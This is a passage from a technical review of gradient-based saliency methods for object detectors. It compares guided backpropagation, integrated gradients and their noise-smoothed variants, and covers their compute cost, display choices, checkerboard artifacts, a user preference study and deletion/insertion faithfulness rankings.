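The difference matters when a user checks the number of steps. In the earlier example, the dog logit was 3 on the photograph and −5 on the black image, so a sum of 7.2 instead of 8 pointed to an error in the IG calculation. If the logit averages 2.2 on the noisy copies, 7.2 is the correct sum for SIG. A user who expected 8, the figure for the clean photograph, would add steps without bringing the sum any closer to it. Captum computes the error for each noisy copy and reports the mean. An error of 0.5 on one copy can cancel an error of −0.5 on another, so it is safer to check the individual errors as well.

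When the baseline is black, SIG also gives black pixels a small attribution, whereas plain IG gives them none. In a noisy copy, a black pixel has the value $\epsilon$, so its attribution is $\epsilon$ times its average gradient along the path. These attributions are positive in some copies and negative in others, so they mostly cancel in the average. If the gradient is steady at 5, with $\sigma = 0.2$ and 20 copies, the remainder is typically about 0.2, compared with 5 for a white pixel with the same gradient. New noise would give a different remainder, possibly of the opposite sign. Faint marks on a black dog in a SIG map may therefore be due only to the added noise.

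### SmoothTaylor, a method between the two

SmoothTaylor, from *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020), combines ideas from IG and SmoothGrad without needing a baseline. It starts from Taylor's theorem, which approximates the score at $x$ from the score and gradient at a nearby point $z$:

$$S(x) \approx S(z) + \sum_i (x_i - z_i)\,\frac{\partial S(z)}{\partial x_i}$$

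The terms of the sum are attributions that explain how $x$ differs from $z$. No single $z$ is an obvious choice, so the method averages over $R$ of them:

$$\mathrm{SmoothTaylor}_i(x) = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \big(x_i - z_i^{(r)}\big)\,\frac{\partial S(z^{(r)})}{\partial x_i}$$

IG averages the gradients along a line and then multiplies by the pixel difference, whereas SmoothTaylor multiplies at each of its points, which are scattered around the image. If these points are noisy copies, $z = x + \epsilon$, SmoothTaylor is a special case of SmoothGrad in which $M$ is the gradient times the noise, with the sign flipped. Goh and colleagues used 100 to 200 copies with $\sigma$ between 0.3 and 0.7 on normalised pixel values. They wanted the points close enough to the image for the approximation to hold but far enough apart for the jumps in the gradient to cancel.

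They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with two classifiers and report less noisy maps than IG's. They improved the results further by tuning $\sigma$ separately for each image, to optimize either the smoothness of the map or its score in a pixel-replacement test. Part of that further gain comes from tuning for the same measures they use to judge the method.

The formula has a weakness that the experiments don't address. If the score depends on a single pixel, $S = 3x$, each noisy copy contributes $-3\epsilon$. These contributions average to zero as the number of copies grows, so the only pixel that matters gets no attribution. With 150 copies and $\sigma = 0.5$, a random remainder of about 0.12 is left. Its typical size is proportional to the gradient, which may be why a map of absolute values can still highlight sensible regions.

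For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at 1.2, again with $\sigma = 0.2$, the exact SmoothTaylor average is 0.048, compared with 1 for IG. The 0.048 comes entirely from the bend in the function. Goh and colleagues say the method loosely satisfies completeness, assuming the noisy copies score about the same as the image. But under that assumption, the total to divide among the pixels is about zero. SmoothTaylor explains why the image's score differs from the scores of nearby noisy images, which is a much narrower question than why the detector found a dog.

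### What the four methods cost

With 20 noisy copies and 50 path steps, explaining a detection's class logit and four box edges costs the following:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| GBP | 1 | 5 |
| SGBP | 20 | 100 |
| IG | 50 | 250 |
| SIG | 1,000 | 5,000 |

The forward counts assume that the software reuses each forward pass for all five scores. Some programs run a new pass for every score, which makes the two columns equal.

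If a backward pass takes 10 milliseconds, the backward passes alone take 0.05 seconds per detection for GBP, 1 second for SGBP, 2.5 seconds for IG and 50 seconds for SIG. For a photograph with a dozen detections, SIG needs ten minutes. With 50 copies, as in the original experiments, SGBP would need as many backward passes as IG, and SIG would need 12,500 per detection.

SIG can take much less compute if it replaces the full grid of copies and steps with a new noisy copy and a random position on its path for each gradient. The average stays the same, and 250 of these gradients per detection, 50 for each of the five scores, take as much compute as plain IG. However, the map is noisier, and its attributions sum only approximately to the score difference, which makes the step check less useful.

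### ODSmoothGrad on RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN

*ODSmoothGrad* (Gwon and Howell, 2023) applies SmoothGrad to two detectors, the one-stage RetinaNet and the two-stage Faster R-CNN, both with ResNet-101 backbones. It smooths plain gradients, not GBP or IG maps. It produces five maps for each detected object, one for the class and one for each edge of the bounding box.

Gwon and Howell wrote two implementations. The first works only with RetinaNet. It selects the anchor boxes whose class score exceeds a threshold and runs the backward pass from the class logit and the four box values. Because it has access to all the logits, it can also explain classes that the detector did not choose. The second starts from the final outputs of Detectron2, the library that contains both detectors, so it is easier to adapt to other detectors. They found smoothed maps from the second implementation clearer than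 single maps from the first. That comparison changes both the target score and the smoothing, so it can't show how much the smoothing contributed.

The paper used 20 noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.05$ but doesn't give the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1 this is 5% noise, half the lower end of the recommended range, but on a scale from 0 to 255 it is 0.02% and would hardly smooth anything. The paper also describes computing the basic gradient map by taking absolute values and the largest colour channel before averaging. If the software does this, its maps are not gradients of a blurred score.

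The paper tracks an object from one noisy copy to the next by matching boxes with an IoU of at least 0.7. A box 100 pixels wide can move sideways by 17 pixels and still match. Overlap is the only criterion the paper mentions, so a box that changes from "dog" to "cat" could apparently still count as the same object.

Gwon and Howell then tested whether the map for an edge highlights that side of the object. They took objects from a random set of COCO classes, keeping only detections with a score above 0.9, and went through these steps:

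1. Blur the map slightly and keep the pixels above 0.32 times its maximum, which turns it into a mask.
2. Cut the object's annotated outline into thirds, from left to right for the left and right edges and from top to bottom for the other two.
3. Measure what share of the mask lies in the third next to the edge, such as the left third for $x_{\min}$.
4. Measure the share that lies in the middle third, for comparison.

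For example, if the mask for $x_{\min}$ has 1,000 pixels, of which 600 lie in the left third of a dog and 250 in the middle third, the shares are 0.6 and 0.25. A mask spread evenly over the object would give roughly equal shares. The researchers divided by the mask's area because measures that also count the object's area would vary with the object's size and orientation.

They plotted the distribution of the shares for both detectors and concluded that the masks overlap significantly with the matching thirds. They attributed the low values partly to imprecise outlines and partly to maps that highlight features outside the object, but reported no separate check of either explanation.

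The test measures whether a map is plausible. A bright strip drawn along the left side of every predicted box would score well without using any gradients, and a map that highlights a fence beside the dog scores badly even if the detector really used the fence to place the edge. The experiment also has no unsmoothed maps for comparison, so it can't show that the averaging helped. It mainly shows that SmoothGrad works technically on both kinds of detector, for edges as well as classes.

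### When noise makes a detection vanish

*NoiseGrad* (2021) notes that noise of 10% to 20% can move an image across a classifier's decision boundary, which changes the prediction. It adds that researchers still don't fully understand why SmoothGrad works. In a detector, the noise may change a dog's label to "cat" or lower the score of its box below the confidence threshold. A frisbee of 20 by 20 pixels will probably go undetected at a lower noise level than a dog that fills half of the same image.

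If the software matches final boxes, as ODSmoothGrad does, a copy without a match contributes no map. The remaining copies are a biased sample, because noise that hides the evidence for the dog tends to remove the detection. Averaging only those copies therefore leaves out the ones where that evidence was weakest.

The one-pixel example shows how large the bias can be. Suppose the detection survives only when $f$ is at least 0.95. At $x = 1.2$ with $\sigma = 0.2$, about 11% of the copies fail this condition. All of them lie below the corner, where the gradient is 1, so leaving them out lowers the smoothed gradient from 0.16 to 0.06, a drop of almost two thirds.

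Counting each missing copy as a map of zeros only multiplies the whole map by the share of remaining copies. This changes the map's brightness but leaves its pattern just as biased.

Reading the original anchor box on every noisy copy avoids this bias because no copy drops out. The user should still know how often the detection vanished, because a map deserves more confidence when the detector still finds the dog in 19 of 20 copies than when it does so in only eight.

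Padmanabhan and colleagues explain a fixed output of the network, which suggests they followed this rule. For Faster R-CNN, the rule also requires fixed region proposals, which they don't mention for SGBP and SIG. If the proposals weren't fixed, some of their smoothed maps for this detector may average over more than one object.

A user can also lower $\sigma$ until the detection persists in nearly all the noisy copies. The frisbee may need a lower $\sigma$ than the dog, and their maps would then differ in smoothness because of the noise level rather than the detector.

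### Does smoothing reveal the network or replace it?

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* treats a smoothed map as the explanation of a surrogate function that stands in for the network. Averaging over noise acts as a low-pass filter on the score, weakening rapid changes and keeping slow ones. Averaging over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the height of a ripple that repeats every $\lambda$ units along some direction in image space by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/\lambda^2}$. With $\sigma = 0.2$, a ripple with $\lambda = 2$ keeps 82% of its height, while one with $\lambda = 0.2$ almost disappears. If the detector relies on such rapid changes, the smoothed map leaves out part of how it works.

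The paper measures the roughness of a map by its expected frequency, which is the average of its spatial frequencies weighted by their strength. Lower values mean smoother maps. The results below are averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. The third column shows results for the small network trained with a smooth activation instead of ReLU.

| Map | Small network with ReLU | Small network, smooth activation | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
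|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.196 | 0.247 | 0.221 |
| IG | 0.396 | 0.205 | 0.253 | 0.221 |
| GBP | 0.300 | 0.202 | 0.294 | 0.222 |

The effect of SmoothGrad depended heavily on the network. It lowered the roughness by 27% on the small ReLU network, but by only 6% on ResNet-50 and less than 1% on the transformer. GBP and the plain gradient have the same value in the two columns without ReLUs, as expected if GBP has nothing to change there. This fits the conclusion that GBP on EfficientDet-D0 is the plain gradient. The experiments did not cover detectors, SGBP or SIG.

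The paper then uses the change in roughness relative to the plain gradient as a proxy for lost faithfulness. On the small ReLU network, this "explanation gap" is 0.104 for SmoothGrad, 0.090 for GBP and 0.007 for IG. The measure ignores the position of the pattern. The paper counts this as an advantage, but moving a map from the dog to the frisbee would not change its gap. The plain gradient also has zero gap by definition, even where it is 0 for a pixel that produced the entire score. A small gap shows that a map is about as rough as the gradient map, which is weak evidence that it identifies the right pixels. Deletion and insertion tests check more directly whether it does.

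The idea of a surrogate is still useful because the user can check part of it with the target scores already computed in the forward passes on the noisy copies. If the dog logit is 3.0 on the photograph and averages 2.9 on the copies, the blurred score is close to the real one at this image. If it averages 0.5, the map explains a function that gives the dog a much lower score. The same comparison works for the position of a box edge, in pixels. Agreement doesn't prove that the gradients are similar, since two functions can have the same value and different slopes, but a large disagreement is a good reason to lower $\sigma$.

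Changing the network can also make the maps smoother. In the table, the plain gradient of the network with the smooth activation is less rough than the SmoothGrad map of the ReLU network, and it explains the network that makes the predictions. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images also made the gradient maps cleaner, even without averaging. Both methods require training a new detector, so they can't explain a detection that an existing one has already made.

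## Comparing the maps by eye

Two maps of the same detection can look different because the methods differ, or because the software converted their values to colours differently. Smilkov and colleagues warn that this conversion can greatly affect how a map looks. A fair comparison of GBP, SGBP, IG and SIG therefore needs identical display settings.

### From numbers to colours

A map starts out with three signed values per pixel, one for each colour channel, and the software has to merge them into one. The earlier pixel with the values 3, −2 and 0 gets 1 from the signed sum, 3 from the largest absolute value and 5 from the sum of absolute values. A neighbouring pixel with the values 2, 0 and 0 gets 2 under all three rules. The first pixel is therefore darker than its neighbour under the signed sum and brighter under the other two rules.

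The order of the steps also affects the result. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) averages the values within each image segment before taking the absolute value, so that positive and negative values cancel.

Many programs then stretch each map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. In a signed map, this moves the zero point. A pixel with no influence ends up at 0.25 if the map runs from −1 to 3, but at 0.75 if it runs from −3 to 1. Stretching each map separately also hides its overall strength, so a map that peaks at 0.001 looks as vivid as one that peaks at 5.

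Clipping a map's highest values at the 99th percentile can erase the pattern within a small object. In a 512 by 512 image, the top 1% is about 2,600 pixels, while a frisbee of 20 by 20 pixels has only 400. If the frisbee contains the highest values, clipping makes it uniformly bright. Clipping at the 99.9th percentile affects only about 260 pixels, so it preserves some of the pattern.

IG has an extra source of sharpness because it multiplies the average gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline. Smilkov and colleagues point out that multiplying by the image can create an edge in the map where the gradients have none. A user can check how much of an IG map's outline comes from the photograph by displaying the average gradient without the multiplication, or by multiplying the GBP map by the same difference.

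Display choices can also change which setup scores best. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) tested this on networks that read heart signals. Attributions for the standard 12-lead recording scored best with absolute values. After the researchers mapped these attributions onto a three-dimensional reconstruction, scaled values scored best, and absolute values lowered one rank correlation to −0.07.

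One solution is to apply the same recipe to every method, as *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) does for brain scans. It takes absolute values, blurs the map, divides by the 99th percentile and removes everything below a threshold. The blur is unsuitable here because it would erase much of the speckle that distinguishes IG from SIG. The following settings suit the four methods better:

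1. Explain the same target score from the same anchor box, with the same noise level and number of copies for SGBP and SIG.
2. Keep the signs while averaging the noisy copies and adding up the colour channels, then take the absolute value.
3. Divide each map by a fixed percentile, cap the result at 1, and print the divisor next to the map.
4. Use one colour map, without blurring or a threshold, and place the map beside the photograph. An overlay makes it hard to tell the map's outlines from the photograph's.

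For IG and SIG, a signed map should accompany the absolute one, because the signs show which pixels raised the score. Padmanabhan and colleagues don't state how they merged channels, clipped or rescaled their maps, so some of the differences between the maps may come from these steps.

### What the 2022 comparison found

Padmanabhan and colleagues inspected maps for many combinations of detector and method, but each published figure covers only a few of them:

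| What the figure compares | Detector | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Class and edge maps for one cat | All three | SGBP |
| All detections in one photograph | EfficientDet-D0 | SIG |
| Top and bottom edges of a chain | SSD with different backbones | GBP |
| A dog labelled as a cat | EfficientDet-D0 | GBP and SIG |

In the cat figure, EfficientDet-D0's map for each box coordinate highlights areas near the matching edge. Padmanabhan and colleagues say this happens "in certain scenarios" but don't count these scenarios or measure the effect with something like ODSmoothGrad's thirds test. Faster R-CNN's maps have a sharp checkerboard pattern. They conclude that newer detectors seem to have better explanations, though they call the relationship weak.

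Three detectors are too few to establish a trend with age, particularly as their backbones and designs also differ. EfficientDet-D0 also has no ReLUs, so its SGBP maps are averaged plain gradients. Comparing IG or SIG maps would be fairer.

To study the backbone's effect separately, the researchers trained SSD with six different backbones to find debris in underwater sonar images. For the same wall, the MobileNet maps showed thin horizontal lines, the ResNet20 maps showed one thick continuous segment, and the VGG16 maps also highlighted other objects. For a chain, the VGG16 maps highlighted the upper half of the box when explaining its top edge and the lower half when explaining its bottom edge. The other backbones' maps didn't show this correspondence. The researchers report consistent behaviour over ten randomly chosen test images.

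The VGG16 detector was also the most accurate of the six, with a mean average precision (a standard accuracy score for detectors) of 91.7%, and it took 300 by 300 pixel images. The other five took 96 by 96 pixel images, and four of them scored between 68% and 74%. VGG16's clearer edge maps could therefore come from its accuracy or its higher image resolution, and perhaps partly from GBP's uneven treatment of signs. The contrast between MobileNet and ResNet20 is stronger evidence that the backbone affects texture, because both used the same image size, though their accuracies also differed (70% and 90%).

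In the master's thesis behind the paper, Padmanabhan concluded from the visual analysis that how well a model can be explained depends more on the model than on the explanation method. The published figures show plenty of variation between models, but they contain too few side-by-side comparisons of methods to show that the variation between methods is smaller.

### Where checkerboards come from

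A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across an image or feature map. With a stride of 2, the kernel moves two pixels at a time, which halves the width and height of the output. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, show how this creates a pattern in the gradient. They take an image of 16 by 16 pixels, all with the value 1, apply the kernel

$$k = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

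with stride 2, and use the sum of the outputs as the score. The kernel covers each pixel exactly once. The bottom right pixel of every 2 by 2 block always meets the weight −1, so its gradient is −1, while the other three have a gradient of 1. Any other image would give the same pattern, because the score is a weighted sum of the pixels with fixed weights.

*Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) describes another cause, uneven overlap. A kernel three pixels wide with stride 2 covers every other pixel in a row twice and the rest once. In two dimensions the counts multiply, so the kernel covers some pixels four times and others once. The backward pass adds a contribution each time the kernel covers a pixel, so some pixels get a much larger gradient than their neighbours.

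A one-pixel kernel with stride 2 is even more extreme, because it skips three out of four positions and sends them no gradient. ResNets often shrink their feature maps this way, which could explain why the pattern is so sharp in Faster R-CNN with its ResNet101 backbone. Padmanabhan and colleagues didn't test the cause.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) attribute the fine-grained part of the gradient mostly to max-pooling, which sends the gradient only to the largest value in each window. In the classifier ResNet50, this part increased sharply at each max-pooling step, and replacing max-pooling with average pooling reduced it. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so the pattern comes largely from the architecture rather than from training. VGG16 gave similar results. But SSD512 uses VGG16 as its backbone, and Padmanabhan and colleagues report the sharp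 checkerboard only for Faster R-CNN, so max-pooling alone probably doesn't explain the checkerboard.

Smoothing with noise doesn't reliably remove a checkerboard pattern. The Faster R-CNN maps that show one are SGBP maps, so they have already been smoothed. Noise changes the pixel values but not where the kernel is applied. Shifting the image by a pixel changes which parts of it line up with those positions, so averaging the maps from slightly shifted copies, after moving each map back into place, should weaken the pattern. A single shift can also test the pattern's source. If the cat moves one pixel to the right and the pattern stays where it was, the pattern comes from the network's layers.

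Herdt and colleagues tried three remedies for the checkerboard pattern on classifiers. First, they averaged four shifted copies of the gradient at each strided layer after the first. In their example this gives every pixel $(1 + 1 + 1 - 1)/4 = 0.5$, and the pattern disappears. Second, they ran each of these layers on four shifted copies of its input and averaged the outputs. This also changed the network's predictions and reduced one classifier's accuracy from 73% to 53%. Third, they replaced the layers with newly trained ones that shrink the feature map smoothly. The deletion score, for which lower is better, got worse by 16.2% with the averaged gradients, 44.2% with the averaged outputs and 11.8% with the new layers. They suspect that strided layers make the original network rely on some pixels more than others, in which case the checkerboard is partly an accurate picture of the network.

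Muzellec and colleagues, by contrast, found that a gradient with its fine detail removed still predicted small changes in the classifier's output almost as well as the full gradient did. Filtering also improved their combined insertion and deletion score, although they had chosen the filter's strength to maximise that score. The two papers used different networks and filtered at different places, so neither establishes how much of Faster R-CNN's checkerboard matters to its detections. The cleaner look of EfficientDet-D0's maps is therefore poor evidence that they explain the detector better.

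### Grain, outlines and spread

Apart from a user-study screenshot that hides the methods' names, only one figure in the 2022 paper puts two methods side by side. It shows GBP and SIG maps of the dog that EfficientDet-D0 labelled as a cat, but the GBP map is actually a plain gradient. The paper has no figure with a true GBP map next to an IG, SGBP or SIG map of the same detection.

The best substitute is a study of the image classifier Inception v3, in which Smilkov and colleagues inspected maps for 200 photographs. GBP gave the sharpest maps, but it often failed on objects in front of a plain background. IG maps were less coherent than smoothed plain gradients, and more of their highlights fell outside the object. Smoothing made both GBP and IG maps more coherent. On a detector with ReLUs, a viewer can therefore expect crisp outlines from GBP, scattered dots from IG, and less speckle from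 SGBP and SIG.

Smilkov and colleagues also compared how well the methods separate two objects in one image. They computed a map for each class, scaled both maps to between 0 and 1, subtracted one from the other, and coloured the result from blue through grey to red. Guided backpropagation separated the classes least well, which fits the evidence that its maps depend only weakly on the class.

IG maps look especially dotted when the object is small. *SAM-Sode* (Tan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used IG with 30 steps to explain a detector of tiny bacteria on images with complicated circuit backgrounds. The maps were fragmented into points that didn't form the shape of a bacterium. An object 10 pixels wide has only about 100 pixels, so a viewer may see just a few bright dots on it. Grad-CAM had the opposite problem, because enlarging its coarse map spread the highlight over the whole box.

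Their remedy passes the bright points and the predicted box to SAM 3, a general segmentation model that outlines objects, and keeps only the points whose outlines fit the annotated box and stand out from the background. The resulting maps look much more like bacteria. But SAM 3 has no information about how the detector works. If a piece of circuitry triggered the detection, the filter would tend to delete the points that revealed it. The paper's title calls the explanations faithful, but its scores measure how well the maps fit the bacterium, not how the detector responds to changed pixels. The paper also doesn't test SIG, which would have shown whether averaging over noise is enough to connect the bright points.

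### Reading a cause into a map

The dog labelled as a cat shows how easily a viewer can go beyond the map. Padmanabhan and colleagues write that the model is clearly "imagining a long tail", and they add that long tails are common among the cats in COCO. The map shows only a streak of pixels with large gradients. Whether the streak affected the label, and whether the detector treats it as a tail, are separate questions that need different experiments:

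- **Does the streak matter?** Paint over it with the surrounding background and measure the cat logit from the same anchor box. Then do the same with patches of equal size elsewhere. The streak matters if covering it lowers the cat logit much more than covering the other patches does.
- **Does it favour cat over dog?** Compute the map of $l_{\mathrm{cat}} - l_{\mathrm{dog}}$. If the streak is missing from this map, it raises or lowers both scores about equally and can't explain the confusion.
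- **Does it act as a tail?** Add long tails to photographs of dogs that the detector labels correctly, and count how often the label changes to "cat". Adding other objects of the same size and colour provides a comparison.

*Black Box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk et al., 2021) introduced a masking method called D-RISE. With it, one could answer the first question without choosing the patches. If the D-RISE map also highlights the streak, the streak is unlikely to be gradient noise.

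In another photograph, EfficientDet-D0's box around a cat left out the tail and had an IoU of 0.69 with the correct box. If the only error were at the bottom edge, the predicted box would cover 69% of the correct height. The map for that edge, $y_{\max}$, highlights the end of the tail. Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the detector responded to the tail but left it out of the box because of features on a nearby monitor.

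The map supports the first half of this account better than the second. Large gradients on the tail mean that small changes there would move the bottom edge, but they don't show what kept the edge too high. Painting over the monitor would test the cause directly. If the bottom edge then drops towards the tip of the tail, the monitor was at least part of the cause. Painting over the tail should move the edge if the detector was using the tail.

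The paper explains a missed couch in a similar way. EfficientDet-D0 gave it a score of 0.31, below the threshold of 0.5, and the map highlights the couch and the cat lying on it. The researchers attribute the miss to the cat, which hides part of the couch. But the cat could also have raised the score, since cats often lie on couches, and a map of absolute values looks the same in both cases. Replacing the cat in the image with more couch would show which explanation is right.

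### Fifty-two people choose between robots

Padmanabhan and colleagues also asked 52 people, including researchers, engineers, students and office secretaries, which maps they preferred. Each person answered seven questions comparing methods. Each question showed one detection and the maps from two methods, labelled Robot A and Robot B, and the participant rated A as much better, slightly better, the same, slightly worse or much worse than B. The software chose the detector, the methods and the target at random, and took the detections from 50 COCO photographs.

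The researchers turned the answers into Elo ratings, a system from chess. Every method starts at 1000. If methods A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected result for A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}},$$

and A's new rating is $R_A + K(s - E_A)$, where $s$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. With $K = 32$, a common choice, the first winner rises to 1016 and the loser falls to 984. A second win over the same opponent adds only 14.5 points, so the final ratings depend on the order of the answers. The paper awards a method 2 points for "much better" and 1 for "slightly better", and takes the same number from its opponent. It doesn't give $K$ or explain how these points enter the Elo formula.

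SGBP came first for SSD512 and EfficientDet-D0, and SIG came first for Faster R-CNN. These two smoothed methods also took the top two places for all the detectors combined. SGBP's two first places came from different methods, because the SGBP maps that participants rated for EfficientDet-D0 were averaged plain gradients.

The study is small for the number of comparisons it makes. Fifty-two people answered seven questions each, for a total of 364 answers. Four methods form six pairs, and three detectors bring that to 18 combinations, with about 20 answers each. If the class and the four box edges count as separate targets, there are about four answers for each target in each combination. A sample screen suggests that box questions showed the edge maps together, which would mean two kinds of target and about ten answers for each.

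Even with 20 answers, if people liked two methods equally and never chose a draw, the answers would split 14 to 6 or more unevenly about 12% of the time, or in about two of the 18 pairs. Pooling all the detectors gives about 60 answers per pair, so the overall preference for smoothed maps is more credible than the ranking for any one detector. Recomputing the ratings many times on resampled and reshuffled answers would show which rankings are stable.

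Each participant also gave three answers about how to show all the detections in one picture. Participants chose polygons drawn around the brightest pixels in 89 of these 156 answers, and none of the four options in 18. The paper mistakenly describes the 89 answers as 89 users. Most people who chose none did so for pictures with more than nine detections or more than three overlapping ones. A polygon is easy to read, but it removes the grain and the differences in brightness, so it is a poor way to compare explanation methods.

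### Why people may prefer the wrong map

Padmanabhan and colleagues asked participants which explanation was more reasonable, understandable and meaningful. The participants saw the photograph, the detection and the maps, but not what happened to the detection when pixels changed, so they could not judge faithfulness. The researchers acknowledge that the answers are subjective and need not reflect which pixels the detector used.

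The examples in the instructions probably also led participants to favour smooth maps that stay on the object. One showed a bowl, with a note that most of the important pixels were on the object. Another showed a person, with a note that the map highlighted other pixels and was "highly noisy". A map that correctly highlighted the monitor beside the cat would therefore be at a disadvantage.

Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, found similar effects when they asked people whether Grad-CAM maps fitted an object. People accepted maps that covered too much of the picture more readily than maps that covered too little. They were also more likely to approve of maps whose values were nearly all either high or low, and their answers depended on whether the same map appeared as a mask, contours or a heatmap. Scattered IG dots leave much of an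 object uncovered, so IG may have been at a disadvantage in the detector study regardless of its accuracy.

The more recent *MorphoSHAP* (2026) gave people a task with a right answer. Each participant saw 20 heatmaps, five from each of four methods, and tried to identify the image's class from four options or "Not sure". They then chose the clearest and most accurate explanation from all four methods. Showing everyone the same number of heatmaps from each method avoids the thin and uneven coverage of random pairs, and the first task measures whether a map helps people, not only whether they like it. But recognising a dog from a heatmap shows that the map highlights dog-like features, which the classifier may not have used.

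For detectors, a study could show participants a map and ask them to predict whether covering the monitor will move the bottom edge of the cat's box. They would score a point if their guess matched the detector's output. A method whose maps lead to more correct guesses helps people understand the detector, even if they find its maps ugly.

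## Measuring faithfulness by deleting and inserting pixels

A person comparing two maps by eye can't see how the detector reacts when pixels change. The deletion test measures that reaction:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important, according to the map.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a fill colour, such as grey.
3. Run the detector on the altered image and record one of its outputs, such as the probability of "dog".
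4. Replace the next few per cent and run the detector again, until no original pixels remain.

The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and puts the original pixels back in the same order. If the map ranks the pixels well, the probability falls early in the deletion test and rises early in the insertion test.

### The area under the curve

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) writes each point of the deletion curve as $f(x_{[x_i = x_0,\, i \in u]})$, where $u$ is the set of pixels removed so far and $x_0$ is the fill value. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes each curve as one score, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

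Suppose the dog's probability is 0.9 on the photograph and falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 as the user removes 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the pixels. Joining the points with straight lines gives an area of

$$0.25\left(\frac{0.9}{2} + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{0}{2}\right) = 0.2875.$$

Removing the pixels in random order might give 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0, for an area of 0.4875. The map's score of 0.2875 is better by 0.2. Without this comparison, a reader can't tell whether 0.2875 is a good score.

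Some researchers remove patches instead of single pixels. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, first converts each map to one importance score per patch. IG maps often consist of scattered dots, so this step can greatly change the removal order. Scores from the pixel and patch versions of the test are therefore not comparable.

### Twenty-eight measures for a detector

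A detection has several outputs to track, rather than the one obvious output of a classifier. Padmanabhan and colleagues track seven quantities as the pixels change: the probability of the predicted class, the IoU between the new box and the original one, the distance the box moves, its width and height, and the two coordinates of its top left corner.

Each test uses both rules described earlier for following the detection: reading the original box (the single-box setting) and looking for a matching final box with an IoU above 0.9 (the realistic setting). Seven effects, two tests and two settings give 28 measures.

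Because of the 0.9 limit, the realistic IoU curve stays between 0.9 and 1 as long as a box matches. When none matches, the researchers assign a value, presumably zero. The area under the curve is therefore roughly the share of the test during which the detector still finds the box, and a box that has drifted to an IoU of 0.85 counts the same as one that has vanished.

For each measure, Padmanabhan and colleagues average the curves over all of a detector's detections and take the area under the average curve. The class maps get one score, and the box score is the average of the scores for the four edge maps. Those four scores were similar for every combination of detector and method, and the researchers conclude that the methods explain all four coordinates about equally well. However, IoU depends on the whole box, so a map for the left edge can score well by highlighting pixels that affect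 the right edge. Tracking $x_{\min}$ while deleting pixels in the order given by the $x_{\min}$ map would be a more specific test, and the researchers also recommend looking at individual coordinates for greater accuracy.

Deleting important pixels should move the box early, so a larger area under the curve should be better when the measure is the distance the box moves. In a figure on deletion, however, the researchers mark a smaller area as better. Their main ranking avoids the problem because it uses only class probability and IoU.

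### How the four methods ranked

The ranking covers eight of the 28 measures for each detector, and rank 1 is best. Each code in the table has three letters: D or I for deletion or insertion, C or B for class probability or box IoU, and S or R for the single-box or realistic setting. For example, DCS tracks the class probability of the original box as pixels are deleted.

| Detector | Method | DCS | ICS | DBS | IBS | DCR | ICR | DBR | IBR | Sum | Published overall rank |
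|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | GBP | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 21 | 3 |
| EfficientDet-D0 | SGBP | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| EfficientDet-D0 | IG | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 4 |
| EfficientDet-D0 | SIG | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 1 |
| SSD512 | GBP | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 3 |
| SSD512 | SGBP | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 12 | 1 |
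| SSD512 | IG | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 32 | 4 |
| SSD512 | SIG | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 17 | 2 |
| Faster R-CNN | GBP | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 | 1 |
| Faster R-CNN | SGBP | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 2 |
| Faster R-CNN | IG | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 31 | 4 |
| Faster R-CNN | SIG | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 21 | 3 |

The published table has two errors. It ranks IG seventh for DBR on SSD512, but there are only four methods and the other three hold ranks 1 to 3, so the table above uses 4. It also ranks GBP first overall for Faster R-CNN, but under the paper's rule that the lowest sum ranks best, SGBP should be first, with 13 against GBP's 15. SGBP should therefore be first on two detectors and SIG on EfficientDet-D0.

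Adding the ranks over all three detectors gives the following sums. Lower is better.

| Measures | SGBP | SIG | GBP | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 41 | 52 | 55 | 92 |
| Class probability | 19 | 23 | 33 | 45 |
| Box IoU | 22 | 29 | 22 | 47 |
| Deletion | 17 | 31 | 27 | 45 |
| Insertion | 24 | 21 | 28 | 47 |
| Without EfficientDet-D0 | 25 | 38 | 34 | 63 |

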